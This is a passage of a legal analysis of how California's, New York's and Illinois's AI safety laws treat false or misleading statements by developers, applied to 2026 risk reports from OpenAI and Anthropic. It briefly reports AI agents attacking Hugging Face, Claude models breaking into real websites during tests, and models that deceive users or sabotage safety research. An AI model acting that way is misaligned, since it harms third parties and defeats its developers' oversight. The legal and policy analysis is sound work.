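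A large developer also faces a penalty if it fails to publish a required document that complies with the act, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The good-faith exemption covers only statements, so it does not excuse these violations. Suppose that Birch, the careful developer from the earlier example, promises in its framework to get two outside reviews before each release. It gets only one, but a clerk records it twice, and Birch's managers check the log and announce that they followed the framework. The exemption would probably excuse the announcement, but Birch could still owe a penalty for breaking its promise.

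This gives developers a reason to promise less. A framework that requires "appropriate outside input" is harder to violate than one that requires two reviews, and a claim to have followed it is harder to prove false.

### Section 11 and California's wording

California's bans on false statements overlap with Section 11 of the Securities Act, the provision at issue in *Omnicare*, but the wording differs in several places.

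| | Section 11 | California's section 22757.12(e) |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | "untrue statement of a material fact" | "materially false" statement |
| Omissions | Leaving out a material fact that the law requires, or that readers need to avoid being misled | "misleading statement"; leaving out required contents is a separate violation |
| Where the statement appears | A registration statement | Anywhere |
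| Honest mistakes | No defense for the company | Exempt if reasonable |
| Who can sue | Buyers of the securities | The attorney general, for penalties |

The most important difference is that California's ban does not include the words "of fact". Justice Kagan relied on those words when she held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement merely because it proves wrong. She noted that a ban on "untrue statements" alone would have covered opinions. On that reasoning, a developer that sincerely but wrongly calls a risk acceptably low has made a false statement under California's law, and only the exemption can protect it.

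A developer could reasonably reply, however, that Kagan made the remark in passing, about a federal statute, and that California's courts need not follow it. The developer could also use her television example to argue that "we believe the risk is low" is true whenever the belief is sincere, whether or not the statute includes the words "of fact". This argument is weaker if the developer writes that the risk is low without saying "we believe".

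The California law's exemption for honest, reasonable statements doesn't settle whether a mistaken risk judgment can be "false". The exemption would be useful even if the ban covered only facts, because it protects a developer that reports the wrong test score due to a software bug it had no reason to suspect. Its existence therefore doesn't imply that the ban also covers opinions. No court has decided the question.

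In practice, the attorney general may rarely need an answer. To show that "the risk is acceptably low" is false, the state would have to prove how large the risk was, which nobody can measure. The state could much more easily show that the sentence was misleading because the developer had ignored its own biologists' warnings. California's version of the omissions clause is the single word "misleading", but it is hard to see how that word could exclude half-truths, which mislead by definition. A developer that says nothing about a risk has probably not made a misleading statement about it, as in *Macquarie*. But if the developer leaves the results of a risk assessment out of a transparency report, the report does not comply with the law, and the developer can owe a penalty even if it misled no one.

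Whether a statement is "materially" false depends on whose concerns count. California's legislators named no equivalent of the reasonable investor, but they wrote in their findings that reporting should give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. They also told courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. Both points suggest judging a statement by its effect on officials and ordinary people. A developer would then find it harder to argue, as Sanofi did successfully, that its audience already knew how experts debate test design.

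### Sincere but unreasonable opinions

A developer must satisfy both halves of the exemption, as a company must under the SEC's Rule 175 on forecasts. Alder, the invented developer with the weekend test, probably satisfies only the first, because its managers believe what they wrote but few people would consider it reasonable to dismiss the risk from biological weapons without asking anyone who knows about them. Alder could therefore face a penalty for a sincere statement if readers would find it misleading.

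Section 11 is harsher in one respect, because a company that issues shares has no defense of reasonable care. Its directors and underwriters can escape liability by proving that they investigated reasonably, believed the statement, and had reasonable grounds for believing it. California's exemption gives the developer itself a similar defense but does not mention an investigation.

That omission makes the exemption ambiguous, because it requires only that the *statement* was reasonable under the circumstances. If independent specialists tested the model for months after Alder published and agreed that the risk was low, Alder could argue that a conclusion shared by careful experts must be reasonable. The state could answer that the circumstances include what Alder had done and knew at the time, which was very little. The state's reading seems better, because the words "under the circumstances"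 would add little if only the conclusion mattered. But the Second Circuit accepted something close to Alder's argument in *Philip Morris*, when it treated the FDA's later agreement as proof that the company's interpretation of its data was reasonable.

It is also unclear how often a misleading statement could be reasonable. A developer that knows outside reviewers objected, and knows readers will assume the reviewers approved, can hardly claim that its silence was reasonable. The exemption is more useful to a developer that did not know the missing fact or could not have foreseen how people would read its words.

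### Who has to prove good faith

The act does not specify whether the developer must prove that its statement was honest and reasonable or the state must prove that it was not. The burden of proof could decide a close case. Suppose Alder's staff kept no notes about why they thought a weekend was enough, and the people who ran the test have since left. Whichever side had the burden would lose, because neither would have evidence.

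California's general rules on the burden of proof favor the state. Section 500 of the Evidence Code normally makes each party prove the facts essential to its own claim or defense. In *Simpson Strong-Tie Co. v. Gore* (2010), the California Supreme Court applied the related rule that a party claiming a statutory exemption must show that it applies. The AI act bans misleading statements but provides that the ban "does not apply" to certain ones, which looks like an ordinary exemption.

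A developer could argue that the state must prove a lack of good faith or reasonableness. Under another part of the same act, if an employee proves that they were punished partly because they reported a danger, the developer must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The legislators evidently knew how to assign a burden to developers and did not do so for false statements. A legislative analysis from September 2025 also describes honest and reasonable statements as not false or misleading. If so, the lack of good faith or reasonableness is part of the violation, and the state would have to prove it.

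The state has the better argument, because the enacted text is phrased as an exemption and the developer holds nearly all the evidence, but no court has ruled on the question.

Other parts of the act make that evidence easier to obtain. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years. Developers may not punish employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the attorney general about a suspected violation of the law, including the ban on misleading statements. The employees must have reasonable cause for their suspicion. Large developers must also let these employees report such concerns anonymously inside the company, and must share the reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. A director who has received a report that the biological tests were inadequate will find it harder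 to claim good faith when the company calls those tests thorough.

### How the exemption entered the bill

The ban originally had no exemption. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on July 16, 2025, described a bill that barred large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they managed it. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to extend the ban to statements about following a framework.

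At that stage, the developer's state of mind affected the size of the penalty instead of whether there was a violation. The committee's amendments set three levels:

- up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, with 30 days to correct a first violation;
- up to $100,000 for a knowing violation without such a risk, or an unknowing one with it; and
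- up to $1 million for a knowing violation that created such a risk, rising to $10 million for later ones.

An honest developer could therefore break the law but would usually pay much less than a dishonest one.

The July version would also have made developers disclose much of the basis for their risk judgments. In each transparency report, they would have had to explain why the evidence led to the stated results, how they decided to release the model, and the limitations of their assessments. From 2030, independent auditors would have checked whether developers followed their frameworks.

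Wiener's amendments of September 5 removed all of this. The second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, for a hearing on September 11, lists the new exemption among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. The amendments also replaced the three penalty levels, which reached $10 million, with a single cap of $1 million, and dropped the audits. They removed whistleblower protection for contractors, so an outside tester who thinks a developer has misreported the results lacks the protection an employee has.

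Business groups still objected that a $1 million fine could punish "good-faith developers for technical mistakes", and unsuccessfully asked for at least 60 days to correct any violation.

The September changes make the *Omnicare* question more important for AI. The July version would have required a developer to publish its reasoning, so readers would have had less need to infer it from the sentence "we believe the risk is acceptably low". The enacted law requires only summaries, so a developer can comply and still leave readers to guess how it got from the results to its conclusion.

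### New York's change of approach

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set a different standard. As passed by the legislature in June 2025, it barred large developers from *knowingly* making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents it required. The state would have had to prove what the developer knew, but penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation of the act's transparency requirements and $30 million for later ones.

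Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on the condition that the legislature amend it. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, legislators introduced the amendment in January 2026, and it became law in March, bringing New York "neatly into alignment with California". The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bans materially false or misleading statements, even if the developer doesn't know they are false or misleading, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Hochul's announcement of the agreement listed maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

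New York thus made violations easier to prove but greatly reduced the penalties. The original text would have protected many careless developers. Alder knew it had tested for only one weekend, but it may not have realized that omitting this would mislead anyone, so the state might have failed to prove a knowing violation. Under the amended text, Alder's ignorance is a defense only if it was reasonable.

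The amendment also removed the explicit reference to omissions. This probably matters little for half-truths, which are still misleading, but it makes it harder to argue that a developer violates the ban by staying silent. New York developers do have separate disclosure duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that these include an annual framework covering risk thresholds and safeguards, and a transparency report before a model's release.

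The two states' clauses are now similar enough that a ruling in one could influence judges in the other. But neither state's courts have to follow the other's rulings, and New York has its own rules about who must prove an exemption.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on July 6, 2026. Dunne (2026) describes it as the third part of what appears to be a coordinated set, sharing its scope, definitions and core obligations with the California and New York laws. AEI compares all three laws and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

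Illinois's main addition is a requirement for independent audits of developers' safety practices. Dunne reports that no other U.S. jurisdiction requires them. The audits begin in 2028, two years before the ones California's legislators dropped would have begun.

Once the law requires an auditor, people who read a developer's statement that "we followed our framework" may reasonably assume that an auditor has checked this and found no serious problem. If the auditor had reported that the developer skipped a required test, the developer would be in much the same position as the company in Kagan's example that says its conduct is lawful despite its lawyers' contrary advice. A favorable audit would help a developer show that its statement was reasonable.

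But a compliance audit provides limited support for a risk judgment. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework even if the tests were too weak to detect the danger. A company can also undermine its auditors, as the SEC alleged Vale did. A developer that cites its audit as evidence of safety would therefore be making a claim about the audit's scope and independence as well as its result.

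### Enforcement so far

California's law has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. No court has yet interpreted any of the three false-statement clauses. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the California act, but OpenAI disputes the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

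California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The suit concerns a July cyberattack by the company's experimental AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI both endangered and misled the public. But the title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not the AI act.

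One likely reason is the AI act's narrow scope. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the act did not cover the attack and that Wiener considered this a mistake. For example, the act treats a developer's loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 version would also have counted property damage.

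The false-statement ban applies even without an incident, so the state could still have argued that OpenAI misdescribed how it managed catastrophic risk. But the Unfair Competition Law is more flexible. It covers deceptive business practices on any subject, whether or not the company meant to deceive anyone, and it has no equivalent of the good-faith exemption. Penalties are up to $2,500 per violation, so the total can be large if a court counts many violations. The state can also use the law to sue over business practices that other statutes forbid, so a breach of the AI act could support a claim under it.

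A developer might still face a claim for deceptive business practices over an honest and reasonable statement that the AI act exempts, because the act's duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws and the act does not limit existing remedies. This could weaken the exemption considerably. The developer would presumably argue that legislators would not have written a specific exemption if the state could avoid it by citing a general law. The word "cumulative" supports the state's position, but the courts have not resolved the question.

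Enforcement will also depend on staff. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reported that the California Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, expected to need eight positions and about $2 million a year to carry out the act, and would need new funding to cover the cost. That money also has to cover reviewing reports and publishing summaries. If a single contested case about a developer's risk judgment took as long as New York's case against ExxonMobil, it could occupy much of the team.

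### Whether federal law will displace the clauses

The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS notes, but opposition alone does not invalidate a state law. An executive order told several agencies to act against state AI laws. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the Department of Commerce had not published its required list of "onerous" state AI laws by June 2026. The Federal Communications Commission was waiting for that list before considering a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had not issued a statement on how far its authority over deception displaces state laws.

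The FTC would have difficulty challenging the false-statement clauses, since its own authority is also meant to stop companies from deceiving people. A developer would struggle to name a federal duty that requires it to mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

Congress could displace the clauses more directly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, whose requirements for the most capable models closely follow the three state laws. The draft's prospects were uncertain, partly because members of Congress disagreed about overriding the states. If Congress replaced the state clauses with its own, adding "of fact" would bring the ban closer to Section 11 and make mistaken opinions harder to challenge as false. Restoring "knowingly" would protect developers that didn't investigate enough to discover they were wrong.

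California's act does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. It also lets a state office accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of California's incident-reporting rules. This option does not cover the false-statement ban, so a developer that reports every incident to a federal agency must still avoid misleading Californians about the risk.

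## Risk judgments that developers published in 2026

Developers choose their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, so the standards in their 2025 frameworks and announcements ranged from loose phrases to a number. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from its more dangerous models. Google DeepMind wrote of reducing risks to "manageable levels", and Meta wrote of reducing them to "moderate levels" before release. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with a biological weapon.

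xAI's standard is the easiest to check, but it does not measure danger directly. A model that answers 1 in 25 such queries would pass, and a persistent user could rephrase a question until the model answered it. A phrase like "manageable levels" does refer to the danger, but the developer decides how much danger is manageable, so readers have to rely on how it made that decision.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

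In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, meaning it might help people carry out serious cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's AI act. It argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model and that OpenAI released it without them. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving users or sabotaging safety research.

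OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied with the law, Nolan reported. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but interpreted it as requiring those safeguards only if a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, which measure related abilities, and that its experts, including an internal Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

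Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

Anyone can judge what the framework required by reading it. But even on OpenAI's reading, its claim that it complied depended on an opinion about the model's autonomy, which was based on tests that might not measure autonomy well. OpenAI disclosed this weakness. If it had written only "we followed our framework", readers would not have known that the claim relied on proxy tests and a contested reading of the rules.

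### How Anthropic rates risk

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, in which it rates several dangers in words such as "very low" and "low". In February 2026, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In a review that May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed with the rating but called the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this".

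Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR criticized the survey's sample size and answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. It repeated this objection in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

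METR accepted the "very low" rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. The rating seems to have been right, but the survey was little reason to trust it.

Anthropic published its next report, the 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), on August 14, covering its models as of July 15. The company supported its rating for misalignment with eight numbered claims. For example, it said a model was "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment across a broad range of situations without Anthropic's knowledge. If a model did, Anthropic thought it was only "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm. It also listed ways it might be wrong, such as that models may recognize tests more often than it believed.

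Anthropic raised this rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company as saying that its claims supported "very low" but that it chose "low" because of "increased uncertainty".

Claude models had broken into real websites during tests that unintentionally gave them internet access. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI. Mowshowitz questioned whether a company that had missed this would reliably notice worse behavior. He disagreed with two of the eight claims but still thought "low" was the right rating.

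Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A developer could accurately write that METR had reviewed such a rating, but many readers would then assume that evaluators had searched the company's records.

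Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, could also have requested an external review of the report. According to Mowshowitz, it had not done so.

Anthropic changed another rating because it had been wrong about a fact. It disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that detect dangerous requests, and then retroactively worsened its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An outsider who read the earlier rating could not have discovered the gap.

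### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the same report, Anthropic made a statement about the speed of its own research. This case is unusually informative because an outside evaluator could compare what the company published with what it wrote privately.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The company warns that as it uses Claude to speed up its own work, people may find parts of the process difficult to understand and control. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet the threshold:

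- A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- The pace of progress could double, so that models improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline rate.

A doubling counts only if automation, rather than factors such as extra staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to speed up progress further. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects such a doubling.

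In its published report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The company added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. Anthropic's best internal tests had become too easy to show how much newer models had improved.

Anthropic expressed more doubt in a private version that it shared with METR. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate there was just below a factor of 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

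On November 5, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. They calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private report. They thought Anthropic had understated the acceleration in public, and that calling it roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two. But Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

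If 1.97 was right, Anthropic's public statement was literally true. But a reader could have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have known that Anthropic considered a figure above 2 plausible. In Anthropic's favor, it had told readers that the speed-up was significant and that its confidence had fallen, and it privately thought its estimate was probably too high. METR's criticism was about how well Anthropic had informed its readers, not whether it broke a law, and METR accepted the risk judgment itself.

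### The evidence readers could not see

METR released a broader study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on model performance, computing power and staffing. The team also interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

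The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks were analyzed, and fell to 1.4 times with other companies' models included. The team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Readers could not easily judge which of these figures to believe, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help rivals do the same. But such redactions would also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the decision to redact.

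METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on that material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR had included a similar notice in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. There it stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

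Readers can learn from these notices how much information they are missing, which they could not learn from a conclusion alone. They still have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they cannot see.

### What Anthropic told investors

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and revised the passage about acceleration twice over the next two weeks. Zinner compared the versions:

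- **October 26:** Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
- **November 2:** It added that this had already happened in the past. In this version, it also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **November 10:** It wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It also deleted a sentence in which it had said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

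Anthropic based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card covered only one model, while the filing was about the direction of the company's research.

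Anthropic sensibly relied on expectations because, as it explained, much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". By the time a benchmark shows that progress has accelerated, the research behind the new models is already finished, so a company that waits for the benchmark may respond too late.

But an expectation is also harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Its redactions also kept METR from describing forecasts for future models. Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the underlying data and the implications of meeting the threshold.

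Some outsiders thought Anthropic could have relied on existing evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's framework, the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Her view does not necessarily conflict with the view of the researchers who doubted that Anthropic had crossed it by July, because the assessment also covered the following months.

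The developers disclosed different amounts of evidence for their judgments, and outsiders examined them in different depth:

| Who decided, and when | Judgment | Disclosed basis | Hedge or limit | Outside response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with its Safety Advisory Group, February | GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy | Proxy tests and internal experts' opinions | No definitive way to measure autonomy | The Midas Project disputed that OpenAI had followed its framework |
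| Anthropic, February | Risk from automated research "very low" | Arguments that included an internal survey | Covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models | METR agreed but found the evidence inadequate |
| Anthropic, August | Misalignment risk "low" | Eight claims with supporting arguments | "Increased uncertainty" | Jurkovic and colleagues conducted a lightweight review |
| Anthropic, August | Risk from automated research "low"; acceleration "not yet by a factor of 2" | Leading indicators | "Less confident" than before | METR agreed about the risk but thought Anthropic had understated the acceleration |
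| Anthropic, November | Threshold met | Expectations for future models and overall progress | Still assessing the data | METR had published its own estimate five days earlier |

### Why the registration statement matters

*Omnicare* is at most an analogy for judges applying the AI laws to what Anthropic writes about risk in a system card. Section 11, however, applies directly to a registration statement once the statement takes effect and the company sells securities under it. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, included the standard notice that the SEC had not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. Investors therefore cannot treat the SEC's involvement as a check on what Anthropic wrote.

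Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that trading began on Nasdaq the next day, after the company raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering.

Section 11 covers the text as it stood when the registration statement took effect. Investors could not base a claim on a sentence that Anthropic deleted before then, though they might use it as evidence of what the company knew. If the threshold passage remained in the final text, investors who bought the shares could ask what the passage implied about the forecasts it was based on.

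Plaintiffs would have to show that any omitted fact was material to an investor, whose concerns may differ from the public's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. An investor might therefore welcome news of faster research that someone worried about losing control of AI would take as a warning.

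Anthropic devoted 90 pages of the filing to risks and warned investors that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mowshowitz still thought that Anthropic had downplayed the danger, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones. A general warning that AI could be catastrophic also gives investors little information about how close a company is to its own threshold.

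Preparing the filing may have led Anthropic to disclose its determination sooner. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. An earlier disclosure would fit Sale and Langevoort's argument that securities law can force companies to reveal information. But Anthropic had already said in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it planned to publish more about acceleration soon, so it might have announced the determination anyway.

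Other developers' statements to investors are also subject to securities law. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, so Section 11 covers the registration statement for that sale. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have been public for years, and investors usually challenge their routine reports under Rule 10b-5. But when such companies sell new bonds to the public, the registration statement often incorporates their recent annual and quarterly reports by reference, so Section 11 can also cover a sentence about AI risk in an annual report. OpenAI was still privately held when Anthropic went public, but Rule 10b-5 also covers private sales of shares, so OpenAI can be liable for misleading the investors who buy them.

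## The Omnicare test applied to a statement that risk is acceptably low

Cedar, a hypothetical company, is a large developer under California's law. In the transparency report it publishes with a new model, Cedar writes, "We believe the catastrophic risk from this model is acceptably low." Cedar has promised in its safety framework that before every release it will test the model for dangerous abilities in biology and cyberattacks, let an outside evaluator examine the work, and ask a panel of seven reviewers whether the safeguards are adequate.

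Suppose Cedar is also selling shares to the public and repeats the sentence in its registration statement, so that *Omnicare* applies directly. No court has ruled on a sentence like this under either law, so the likely results for Cedar are analysis rather than settled law.

### Who the reader is

Under *Omnicare*, the reader is a reasonable investor. A catastrophe would matter to that investor because it could bring lawsuits and stop Cedar from selling its model. But someone who owns shares in a hundred companies might accept a small chance of losing the money in one of them. People who could die in an attack cannot spread their risk this way.

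California's AI act does not specify from whose perspective to judge whether a statement is misleading. Judges might borrow a standard from the state's consumer-protection laws. Under those laws, they consider whether a statement would probably mislead a significant portion of ordinary consumers acting reasonably. If a company aims a statement at a particular group, judges consider what members of that group know. For example, a leaflet for surgeons has to be clear to a reasonable surgeon, but not to every patient.

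New York law has a test similar to the one in *Omnicare*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) is part of the General Business Law, which also contains section 349, a general ban on deceptive business practices. The state's highest court interpreted that section in *Pension Fund v. Marine Bank*. A bank had given two nonprofit union funds the savings account forms for profit-making businesses, and for about seven years it paid them no interest on deposits above a cap. Kaye (1995) limited deceptive practices to those "likely to mislead a reasonable consumer acting reasonably under the circumstances".

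She added that a business does not have to work out what each customer needs to know, but that the case is quite different when "the business alone possesses material information" relevant to the consumer and does not provide it. Cedar is in much the same position, because nobody else knows exactly how it tested its model.

The analogy is imperfect because section 349 mainly protects people who buy things, and a catastrophe could kill people who have never used Cedar's model. But a system card's technical character would not be an obstacle. In *Himmelstein, McConnell, Gribben, Donoghue & Joseph, LLP v. Matthew Bender & Company*, Rivera (2021) applied section 349 to a manual of landlord-tenant law, reasoning that legal professionals are a subclass of consumers.

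The required contents of a transparency report suggest a general audience. California requires developers to list the languages a model supports and give any "natural person" a way to contact them, which would be odd in a document meant only for specialists. For the sentence about risk taken by itself, the best choice of reasonable reader is therefore a careful member of the public, who knows that experts can be wrong but does not know how developers usually test models. If Cedar also prints a table of results that only specialists can interpret, a court could reasonably ask how a specialist would read the table.

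Experts are not necessarily harder to mislead than laypeople. Someone who evaluates AI models for a living knows that developers sometimes test an earlier version of a model, and might not assume that Cedar tested the final one. But they would expect Cedar to have tried hard to draw out the model's dangerous abilities, for instance by testing it with its safeguards switched off. A layperson would probably assume that Cedar tested the final version and not think about the safeguards.

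Regulators read different documents. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to the California Assembly. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, large developers will send similar summaries to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which must consider passing them on to the attorney general.

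Both states' bans on misleading statements appear to cover these summaries, because neither ban is limited to published statements. But the permission to redact applies only to documents a developer publishes. If Cedar left an evaluator's warning out of a confidential summary, it could not rely on that permission, and an official could reasonably conclude from the omission that there had been no warning.

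Cedar may have to satisfy several audiences. Cooley's *New state AI laws create dual misrepresentation risk* (2026) warns that companies now make disclosures about AI to different audiences, on different timelines and in different formats. If these disclosures conflict with what a company tells investors or customers, it could be liable under both the AI statutes and securities or consumer-protection law. If Cedar told investors that its tests were preliminary but told the public only that the risk was acceptably low, the attorney general could use the warning to investors as evidence that Cedar had misled the public.

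### What inquiry the sentence implies

Cedar's own statements are the best guide to what readers may expect. Its framework has to describe how Cedar tests models, reviews safeguards and uses outside evaluators. New York requires this description to be "in detail", a phrase missing from California's law. Someone who knows that Cedar promised an outside evaluation, and then reads that Cedar believes the risk is acceptably low, will naturally assume that the evaluation took place.

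These promises also narrow the disagreement between Justices Kagan and Scalia over whose idea of a sufficient inquiry counts. In *Omnicare*, Scalia argued that a listener relies on the expert to judge how much investigation a question needs. Cedar has already published its judgment of how much is needed, so if it does much less, it falls short of its own standard as well as the reader's. Cedar might reply that it had changed its mind about how much work was necessary, but California's law would have required it to publish and justify any material change to its framework.

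Current practice supports a weaker inference. In 2026, developers relied on evidence as weak as proxy tests and an internal survey, and METR's outside reviews varied greatly in depth. Someone who knew this would expect only some testing and some review. Under *Omnicare*, a reasonable investor considers industry custom, so a careless industry could lower what investors expect, but members of the public who don't know the custom have no reason to expect less.

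Published standards supply some of the missing detail. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends measuring a system's performance under conditions similar to actual use. It also recommends involving independent assessors, or internal experts who were not its front-line developers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also voluntary, generally calls for independent external evaluations of the most capable models. Neither document sets an acceptable probability of catastrophe. But Cedar has to describe how it incorporates national and international standards into its framework, so readers can see which ones it claims to follow.

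From Cedar's sentence, a reasonable member of the public would probably infer at least that:

- Cedar tested this model, or one so similar that the results carry over, for the dangers covered by its framework;
- people who understand those dangers did the work or reviewed it;
- someone considered how much risk would be acceptable, instead of just assuming that the risk was low enough; and
- Cedar knew of nothing that seriously undermined its conclusion.

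The same reader would not infer that the tests were conclusive or that every reviewer agreed.

### Six versions of the facts

In all six versions, Cedar sincerely believes its sentence. The assumed reader is a member of the public in the California column and an investor in the *Omnicare* column.

| What happened | Likely result under *Omnicare* | Likely result under California's clause |
|---|---|---|
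| Cedar tested an earlier version of the model but not the one it released | Misleading if the later changes could have affected the results, because investors would expect tests of "this model" | Misleading on the same condition; the good-faith exemption fails if Cedar knew about the gap and had no good reason to think it harmless |
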